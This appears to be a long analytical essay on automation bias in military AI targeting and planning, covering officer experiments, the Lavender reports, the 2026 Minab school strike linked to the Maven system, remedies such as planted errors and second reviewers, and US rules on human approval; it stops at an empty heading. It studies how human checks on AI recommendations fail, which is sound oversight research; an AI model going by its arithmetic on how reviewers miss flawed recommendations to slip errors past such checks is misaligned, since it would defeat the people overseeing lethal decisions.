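A high approval rate can be consistent with good review. If 97 percent of a tool's recommendations are sound, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent. An officer who accepts a fuel calculation from a program that has been right 10,000 times in a row is using limited time well.

Officers show automation bias when they accept a program's recommendation despite available evidence that should make them doubt it. Suppose the program recommends sending a tanker to a base, and a weather report on the next screen shows that the runway is flooded. An officer who approves the flight without reading the report shows automation bias, and so does one who reads it but assumes the program already accounted for the flood.

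*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from the think tank CSET, distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from a machine. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. A summary that leaves out an important cable can cause an error of omission.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. An officer can lose an aircraft by overruling a correct warning about a tanker's fuel, as well as by accepting a false reassurance.

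### How review turns into rubber-stamping

Time pressure is the most obvious reason officers pass recommendations through unchecked. An officer with 60 recommendations and an hour has one minute for each. Seeing that a plan has a route and a time takes a few seconds, but phoning the base to ask about its fuel takes ten minutes, so the officer skips the call first. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute calls the result "accept-and-forget thinking", in which a leader moves on, assuming that the machine has already vetted the answer.

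Polished writing makes machine recommendations harder to check. A tired captain's draft has gaps and crossed-out figures that show a reviewer where to look. A language model writes its guess about a runway in the same confident prose as the runway's measured length. War on the Rocks argues that better models may be harder to review because persuasive reasoning can conceal a weak assumption. A reviewer also has to find the doubtful figures, which an officer who had built the plan would remember.

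The screen's design can also encourage officers to approve recommendations without checking them. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written reason, a busy officer will tend to approve borderline cases. A button that approves the whole list makes unchecked approval even more likely.

Skills also fade with disuse. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that people can't concentrate on a job that is mostly doing nothing, and that they eventually lose the ability to supervise the machine. The CSET study gives the example of an Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice disrupted its speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. The accident raised concern that automation had left pilots with too little practice, though many confusing alerts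 also contributed to the crash. A planner who hasn't built a refuelling schedule for two years may similarly struggle to see what is wrong with one.

When several people share responsibility, each may leave the checking to someone else. The operations officer might assume that intelligence has confirmed the target, intelligence might assume that the lawyer will object if something is wrong, and all of them might assume that somebody tested the software. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes a related worry, that people take less care when they can blame a tool for the outcome. This is a plausible concern raised by pessimists, not an experimental result.

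A reviewer may see only the data that the machine used, so a human check has the same limits as an automated one. If a decoy looks like a missile launcher in a satellite image, an officer can study the recommendation for an hour and still approve it.

### Patriot and Aegis

The CSET study compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors to destroy them, and both can fire automatically with a person watching who can stop the firing. The Army and Navy organised the people who operate these systems very differently.

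Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, because a crew has very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Crews trained with rote drills and knew the system had done well in the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot misidentified coalition aircraft in two incidents, which killed three people. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the friendly-fire incidents that year the system was in semi-automatic mode, so an operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. They quote a researcher who concluded that such a system with a poorly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system". An official 2005 review also blamed unsuitable displays, software and procedures, so the operators' trust was one of several failures.

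The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction. But in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to the study, Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend.

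These cases show that both kinds of error can kill, but they don't show which service had the safer arrangement. There were only a few accidents, and the study doesn't count how many contacts each system handled correctly. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of how the Vincennes crew had trained. The Navy's use of several people has a clear weakness, because people who sit in the same room and expect the same attack can easily make the same mistake.

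### What the experiments found

The best-known experiment on AI advice in a national security task used civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to identify a partly or fully obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had completed extensive testing, and whether the advice was right.

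Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. After advice from an AI, the probability of a change was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for people with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That may be right, but the percentages include both switches from wrong answers to right ones and the reverse, so they don't show who made more mistakes.

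Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did measure mistakes. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets made only 20 such mistakes, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 12 percent.

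West Point's training may explain part of this difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to follow an adviser they are told has passed extensive tests, so some of the civilians' "automation bias" may have been justified trust in a misleading description. The cadets also responded to the description, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to them.

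The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. The paper says the figure covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the cadets' total of 516 trials nearly equals the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). The count therefore seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

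*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to the work of a real headquarters. The researchers built a replica of a targeting system that the Israeli military uses and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky does not say how large the gap was and cautions that this is a single study.

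The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a machine, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes. If reviewers approved 60 percent of the software's proposals and 70 percent of the analysts', regardless of quality, they would show an aversion to the software but still approve 60 percent of its bad strikes. Similarly, extra detail could lead people to approve more strikes without getting better at spotting bad ones. Participants also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful.

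Surveys of serving officers measure what they say they would trust. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about imaginary AI systems for strategic decisions, whose features varied at random. Their trust depended on a combination of the system's technical performance, its military use and the level of oversight. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes an earlier survey with nearly 100 responses, in which each officer rated nine scenarios. That survey used a convenience sample, so the officers may not be typical even of their own services. Officers who set strict conditions in a questionnaire may also be less strict when they have 40 recommendations to review at 03:00.

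Only the two aircraft tests clearly imposed a time limit, and having a few seconds to look at a wing is very different from being in the tenth hour of a shift. No published experiment appears to have given serving officers campaign plans with known errors under a wartime workload. So the experiments can't show, for example, how far officers relied on Maven before the Minab strike in the Iran war.

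### The testimony about Lavender

The most serious claim of rubber-stamping in war concerns Lavender, an AI system that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in Gaza. According to Responsible Statecraft, Israeli military sources told the magazine +972 that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be Hamas militants. *Black Box Warfare* states that the system identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war. It also repeats reports that many operators approved the system's suggestions "in as little as 20 seconds", in a passage quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*.

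Ten officers could review 37,000 names in about two ten-hour days at 20 seconds per name, but they would need 185 such days at half an hour per name. This shows why a headquarters with such a long list would be tempted to review it quickly, but it doesn't show that this one did.

The IDF disputes the account. In a statement carried by Today in the Markets, it described the system as a database that analysts used to verify targets they had already identified. It also said its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* adds that military lawyers must sign off every target, even if there are hundreds in a day. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE says that only a commander can make the final decision to use force.

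These replies describe the rules, while the magazine's sources described what people did. Both accounts could be true, because an officer can complete an individual assessment in 20 seconds if it requires only a glance and a click. That doesn't settle whether such an assessment would satisfy the law.

In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues argue that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and they cite a later Washington Post investigation. In their view, the IDF's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, automation bias among operators wasn't the main problem. A commander who accepts names with a 90 percent chance of being correct has accepted that one in ten may be wrong, and an operator who approves those names quickly is carrying out that policy.

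The 20-second figure is testimony from the magazine's sources, who had inside knowledge but were describing a secret process. The IDF has an interest in defending its procedures. Outsiders can't verify the figure without records of how long reviews took and how many names the operators rejected.

### How many errors get through?

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 3 percent are flawed. If reviewers miss half of the 30 flawed recommendations, 15 get through. The table shows how many get through at other volumes and levels of review.

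| Recommendations | Flawed | Missed if reviewers catch 80% | Missed if they catch 50% | Missed if they catch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 6 | 15 | 24 |
| 7,200 | 216 | 43 | 108 | 173 |

In a real headquarters, a higher volume of recommendations also tends to make review worse. Four officers who each work ten hours can spend 24 minutes on each of 100 recommendations, 2.4 minutes on each of 1,000, or 20 seconds on each of 7,200. If 3 percent of recommendations are flawed, and the share of flaws the officers catch falls from 80 to 50 and then 20 percent, the number they miss would rise from 0.6 to 15 and then 173. They would miss 288 times as many flaws while handling 72 times as many recommendations.

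Such volumes are plausible. Shereshevsky illustrates the change by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. If 3 percent of the targets were flawed and reviewers missed half of those, bad approvals would rise from one or two a year to about 274.

More accurate software helps, but by less than its error rate suggests. A research review cited in the West Point study found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose the flaw rate falls from 3 to 2 percent, but reviewers relax and catch only 20 percent of the flaws instead of half. Then 16 flaws per 1,000 would get through, up from 15. If the flaw rate fell to 1 percent, the relaxed reviewers would let only 8 through, so a large enough improvement in the software outweighs the complacency.

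Stricter review can also block sound recommendations. If the same reviewers wrongly reject 5 percent of the 970 sound ones, they lose about 49 of them while stopping 15 bad ones. This is worthwhile if a bad recommendation could kill civilians and a rejected one only delays a strike. It may not be for supply flights, where a rejection could leave a unit without ammunition.

### Do the remedies work?

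**Independent judgement**, where the officer writes down an answer before seeing the machine's, has the best support. A 2025 review, also cited in the West Point study, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. The West Point cadets always had to answer first, which may partly explain why they followed so little bad advice. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helped.

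This remedy is also the slowest, because the headquarters saves no time if an officer has to write a whole course of action before reading the software's version. The headquarters could instead ask the officer to write down only which base they would use and what would rule it out. Or it could require a full independent answer for 50 of the 1,000 recommendations, chosen at random, which would take a little over eight hours of staff time at ten minutes each.

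**Planted errors** would let a headquarters measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes, much as airport security tests screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. A supervisor might add 20 false recommendations to the 1,000, which increases the workload by 2 percent. If officers catch ten of them, their true catch rate is probably between 27 and 73 percent. If they catch 50 out of 100, the range narrows to between 40 and 60 percent, but the workload increases by 10 percent.

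No published trial appears to have tested planted errors with a military planning staff, so their effect on the staff's vigilance is unknown. Someone also has to write realistic errors and make sure none of them reaches a unit. For strikes, it would be safer to plant errors only in exercises or in a separate copy of the day's recommendations.

**Second reviewers** roughly double the review time. If each reviewer catches half of the 30 flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, the second cuts the number that get through from 15 to 7 or 8. The gain is smaller if both use the same data. Suppose 10 of the 30 flaws come from false database entries that nobody can detect on the screen, and the first reviewer catches 15 of the other 20. An equally good second reviewer would miss about one of the remaining five and all ten from the false entries, so about 11 would still get through. The second reviewer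 should therefore use a separate source. Even then, several trained people can agree on the wrong answer, as happened on the Vincennes.

**Displaying uncertainty** takes just a few seconds, but it helps only if the stated confidence is accurate. The cadets put more trust in advisers labelled as well tested, even though the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the label changed their behaviour without indicating whether the advice was right. The 2025 review also found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

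Accurate confidence scores would let officers spend more time on the recommendations most likely to be flawed. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations for two minutes each takes about 33 hours. In the same time, officers could spend six minutes on each of the 200 least certain and one minute on each of the others. If 30 of the 1,000 were flawed and two-minute reviews caught half of them, 15 would get through. If 24 of those flaws were among the 200, and officers caught 80 percent of flaws in six-minute reviews and 30 percent in one-minute reviews, only 9 would get through. But if the software gave high confidence scores to most of the flawed recommendations, leaving only 6 among the 200, then 18 would get through, which is worse than giving every recommendation the same attention.

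All four remedies improve a check that comes late, when time is shortest. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that this is the least reliable time to fix an algorithm's errors. Correcting one database entry in the morning can prevent 50 bad recommendations in the afternoon, with far less effort than catching them one by one. A headquarters would still need the late check to catch anything that changes after the software runs, such as a bus full of civilians stopping beside the target.

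## How was AI used to prepare targets in the Iran war, and what went wrong at Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the compound of a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military had listed the school as a military site, and several people reviewed the target without noticing the mistake.

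Minab is the best-documented case of a headquarters approving a bad target that had passed through an AI system, but most of the documentation is second-hand. The main account is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, based on more than two dozen unnamed current and former US officials. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* retells it at length. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

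### What Maven did in the campaign

US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System to prepare its targets. Maven drew on more than 150 data inputs, according to NDTV. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, described the screen to Democracy Now! as "Google Earth for war". It shows a map with white dots, each labelled with information such as its coordinates, what is there and whether it is friend or foe. An officer with 1,000 dots to review will probably rely heavily on those labels, and the label for the Minab school was wrong.

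The Washington Post reported in March that Maven generated and ranked targets, according to The New Indian Express. Adm. Brad Cooper of Central Command said at the time that people always made the final decision. If so, Maven only recommended targets.

According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, staff in earlier conflicts could need hours to list proposed targets and assess whether each one fitted the operation's objectives, but before the attack on Iran, Maven helped staff do much of this in minutes. Staff can assemble such a list, however, without looking at a recent photograph of any building on it.

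US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Hudson, in an opinion article, writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The two figures are not directly comparable, since several strikes can hit one target. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to displaying it on a map.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, goes further in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), calling the campaign the first large combat operation that AI "really" drove and made much more productive. He has an obvious interest in describing it that way. Testing his claim would require knowing how many of the targets were in US databases before the war, as the Minab site was.

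### Accounts of Claude's role

Reports disagree about what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did in the campaign. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* calls it Maven's "brain" and says Maven was built on it. Maven can't originally have been built on Claude, because Project Maven began in 2017 and Anthropic released Claude in 2023. But Palantir could have added Claude later and made it important to how officers use the system.

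The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic’s Claude and CIA Intelligence* (2026) connects Claude with the timing of the opening attack, which it says Israel and the US moved from night to day after learning that Iranian leaders would meet in Tehran. Helping to time an attack is a different task from compiling a list of 1,000 sites. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that, contrary to early accounts, a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets.

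These accounts can be reconciled if a language model summarised intelligence reports for thousands of users, making it important to the campaign, while other software ranked the targets. NDTV's account of the Pentagon inquiry blames reliance on the AI "embedded in" Maven, a phrase that could mean a language model, older image-recognition programs or both. There is no public evidence that Claude proposed the school as a target or reviewed its record.

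### How the school stayed on the target list

The site once belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the US military listed it as an IRGC facility. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A wall separated them by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, according to the Slovenian report *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*.

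In 2019 US intelligence analysts noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies the targeting process. Seven years later, the main database still listed an IRGC facility. In the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, a US official similarly said that one analyst had identified the building as a school but that other staffs and agencies didn't learn of it.

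NDTV cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But an image that old would date from about 2019, when the playground was already visible. The image may have been older than reported or too coarse, or the officials may have failed to recognise what they saw. Buying newer images would fix the first two problems but not the third.

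Negotiations with Iran collapsed in late February, and the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening assault. According to The New Indian Express, staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Analysts could not update all the records in time, The New Arab reports, citing CNN. The school's record went into Maven with those of the other candidates, still under its old classification, and Maven listed the school as a recommended target for the first day.

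People then reviewed it. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all had a part in the process, and confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. The Slovenian report lists three questions that came up before the final decision:

- Was the target lawful?
- Was there enough intelligence?
- Had the military taken reasonable steps to reduce the danger to civilians?

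The answer to all three was yes.

These reviews gave little protection, apparently because they all relied on the same database entry. The lawyer's answer, for example, depends on what the intelligence staff say the building is.

The neighbouring base may have made the error harder to see. Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. Associated Press found that the school was inside the base's outer wall but separated from the base by a fence. Each building needed its own check, because a reviewer who asked only whether the compound was in military use could have received a correct yes and still approved a missile for the school building.

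No specialist in civilian-harm mitigation reviewed the site. These specialists map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. Their review was customary but not mandatory, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

On the morning of the attack, teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. Some families were still waiting when the missiles hit. The Associated Press reported that munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound. Four days after the attack, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) had already suggested that the school was hit as part of a precision strike on the base and that outdated information might explain why.

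### How many people died?

A Minab resident told Associated Press that doctors at the local hospital estimated they had at least 108 bodies by the end of the first day and thought this was an undercount. Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths the next day and later 168. Hudson gives a range of 155 to more than 175 for Iranian official figures, and Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* uses 175. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reported in March that the agency could not reach the site to verify the toll.

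The most reliable count comes from Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian casualties. Its researchers identified 123 dead children, all aged 13 or younger. Associated Press reports that Airwars also named 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents, and put the death toll between 157 and 168. The researchers worked from open sources, without access to the site.

### Bad data, haste, staff cuts or trust in the software?

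Of the explanations for what went wrong at Minab, the wrong database entry has the strongest evidence. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the military's preliminary findings pointed to outdated targeting data, and later accounts from CNN, Associated Press and Bloomberg agree. The four outlets' unnamed sources may overlap, so their reports aren't four independent confirmations. But commercially available satellite images show that the site had changed. If the entry had been correct, the school would probably not have been on the target list.

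Poor image recognition is a much less likely cause. Pentagon data published in 2024, and repeated by Air Force Times, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are old, and they measure object recognition in images. At Minab, the US military already had a classification for the site, and it was wrong.

Haste helps explain why the entry remained. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguished this campaign from one in which forces must respond to an attack. "A rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing," she told Bloomberg. The United States chose when to start, so it could in principle have delayed the attack or left unchecked sites off the first day's list.

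A simple calculation illustrates the time pressure. If a single person had to approve 1,000 targets, the average time for each would be:

| Working hours per day | Over one day | Over three days |
|---|---|---|
| 24, without a break | 86 seconds | 4 minutes 19 seconds |
| 12 | 43 seconds | 2 minutes 10 seconds |

This isn't an estimate of what happened at Central Command, because several people shared the reviews, some targets probably had thick files from earlier years, and nobody has published how long the Minab review took. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to consult another source. The false entry had been in the database for years, and rereading it for 20 minutes wouldn't have exposed the error.

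Some former officials blame the people who cut the civilian-protection staff. One told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of those cuts and of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The cuts removed about 90 percent of the staff in these teams across the Pentagon, leaving fewer than 20 people. Wes Bryant, who used to work in one of the affected offices, said the cuts also stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals.

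The argument is plausible because these specialists look for civilians, while most of the other reviewers start from a suspected military site. Over three 12-hour days, ten specialists could have spent about 22 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and one could have spent about two minutes. Nobody on the team looked, though even two minutes might have been enough to find a school that was marked on Google Maps.

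The cuts removed a chance to catch the mistake, but a full team might have missed it too. ProPublica reports that Bryant was a senior adviser in the programme, so he has a stake in showing that it worked. He says the no-strike list was already well known to be out of date when he was there. Congress ordered the creation of his office in late 2022, and the false entry remained on the list through the two years before Hegseth arrived.

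The evidence that personnel trusted Maven too much is harder to assess. Officials told Bloomberg that some military personnel expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and that it was unclear why they expected this. If they skipped their own checks because Maven flagged nothing, that was automation bias. But the reports don't establish how many people expected this or whether any of them reviewed the school.

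A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

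Palantir could be right about its contract even if officers relied on a check that the software didn't perform. A screen that combines 150 sources may give the impression that the software has compared them with each other. Training could have corrected that impression, and so could a label on each target showing when somebody last verified it.

On present evidence, the failure began with the false entry, and the other three factors made it less likely that anyone would find it. It is still unclear how much each factor mattered. A review by the civilian-harm team or an automatic warning about the record's age might have saved the school despite the rush.

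### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's formal inquiry began in March 2026. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials said the formal inquiry had been effectively complete for several months. For comparison, after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

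In October, advisers to Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early November. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but that deadline may have little effect while the Pentagon still says the investigation is ongoing.

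A UN-backed fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Common Dreams reports that the mission called the school "the intended point of impact", which would rule out a missile that was aimed at the base and missed. The mission also concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, saying it had accomplished nothing for human rights.

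The mission's legal conclusion doesn't explain how the software contributed. To find out, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed about the school, who opened the record and whether anyone consulted another source.

### What Palantir changed in Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the changes told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies, Zee News reports. There are no public figures on how many errors the functions find, how many they miss or how often they raise a false alarm.

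Even an imprecise check could be useful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags eight of them along with 5 percent of the correct ones. Officers would have about 58 flagged targets to investigate, which would take 29 hours at half an hour each, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. But the two errors the software missed would still be on the list, and officers might have more reason to assume that an unflagged target was correct.

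Whether the new functions would have caught the Minab error depends on which sources they can access. If they compare a target's record with recent satellite images or public maps, they probably would have caught it. If they search only the main intelligence database, they would find the same false entry and miss the analysts' note from 2019. It also matters whether a warning blocks the target until somebody resolves it or a busy officer can simply dismiss it.

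The Pentagon expanded Maven without waiting for the inquiry. Feinberg ordered that it become a permanent program nine days after the strike. Hudson contrasts this with the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed limit. He asks why Maven has no equally clear public requirement to slow down after grave civilian harm.

Shutting Maven down during the war might not have made targeting safer, since officers would have gone back to slower tools with the same false entries. Central Command could have addressed the known fault with a narrower rule, suspending strikes on fixed sites until someone had compared each building with a recent image and a public map.

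## Which actions need human approval, and can the record show how it was given?

The Pentagon's best-known rule on human control of AI applies to weapons and largely leaves out the software that helps put a building on a target list. Other rules cover that software, but only in general terms. They make people responsible for the result without listing which steps need a person's approval or what a headquarters has to record.

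### Directive 3000.09

The rule for weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it bans no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The requirement is looser than keeping a human in the loop, because a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on.

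The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exception applies, such as defending a base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive this review in an urgent case. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, doesn't need the review. It can find possible targets, point them out to the operator and prioritize the selected ones.

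The directive doesn't cover most planning software because it applies only to weapon systems. It also excludes unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, so it doesn't cover an agent that redirects a surveillance drone or blocks a network connection. The boundary is somewhat debatable because the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system to include the equipment the weapon needs to work. A program that sends coordinates straight to a launcher is closer to such equipment than one that fills in a briefing slide. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

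Even with that change, the software would count as semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review as long as an officer picked each target. But it would have to meet the directive's other requirements, which would suit a headquarters well. These include realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, further tests after changes, a screen that shows clearly what the operator must do, and data sources that staff can audit.

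The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* expressed hope that the update would tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons and the newer idea of "agentic warfare". No updated text appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

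The same memorandum rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, a Biden-era order whose accompanying framework told agencies to keep an inventory of high-impact AI uses. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the civil-liberties group EPIC objects that the replacement gives agencies little information on how to protect people's rights. The new memorandum does order standard methods for testing AI and a new governance policy with reporting requirements. It also holds commanders accountable for obligations on censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but their responsibility for a plan with a wrong fuel figure still comes from ordinary military law.

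### The duty to verify a target

The law of war applies to planning software through the people who use it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and refrain from an attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

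The word "plan" covers a staff officer who accepts a machine-made target list as well as the commander who approves a strike from it. Software can't hold a legal duty, so an agent's check counts only as part of what the officers did to verify the target.

When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that "feasible" means "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Better software probably raises this standard. If a program can compare 1,000 buildings with recent images in an hour, a headquarters that owns it will struggle to argue that it couldn't check them. But faster planning leaves less time to phone an analyst, and lack of time is a weaker excuse if the headquarters, rather than the enemy, set the deadline.

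The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It still accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and since 2023 the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* has required commanders to presume that a building is civilian unless the available information shows otherwise. Every other NATO member except Türkiye has ratified the protocol. A British officer and an American officer in a NATO headquarters may therefore check the same target under different legal instruments, though the written duty to verify is much the same.

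Article 57 doesn't require anyone to keep a record. Without one, both the officer and an investigator will have trouble showing what, if anything, the officer did to verify a target.

### Traceability on paper

The Pentagon's own policy comes closer to requiring records. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI that apply across the department, to planning tools as well as weapons. One of them, "traceable", requires relevant personnel to understand the technology and how the developers built it, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation".

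A supplier could meet this standard with a thorough manual on how it built and tested a planning tool, even if the headquarters kept no record of how individual officers used it. The principle's future is also uncertain, because the Pentagon's AI office must revise its AI guidance under the January 2026 strategy, according to Holland & Knight.

NATO's AI strategy, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, contains a similar principle of "explainability and traceability". British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The British defence ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, is broader than the American weapons directive because it covers AI throughout defence. None of these policies lists which steps of a campaign plan a person must approve.

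The most specific record-keeping rule applies to programmers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026 and requires teams that write software with AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. The published duty to keep a record is therefore clearer for a programmer who uses a language model to repair a tanker-scheduling tool than for a planner who uses that tool.

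### What has Congress required?

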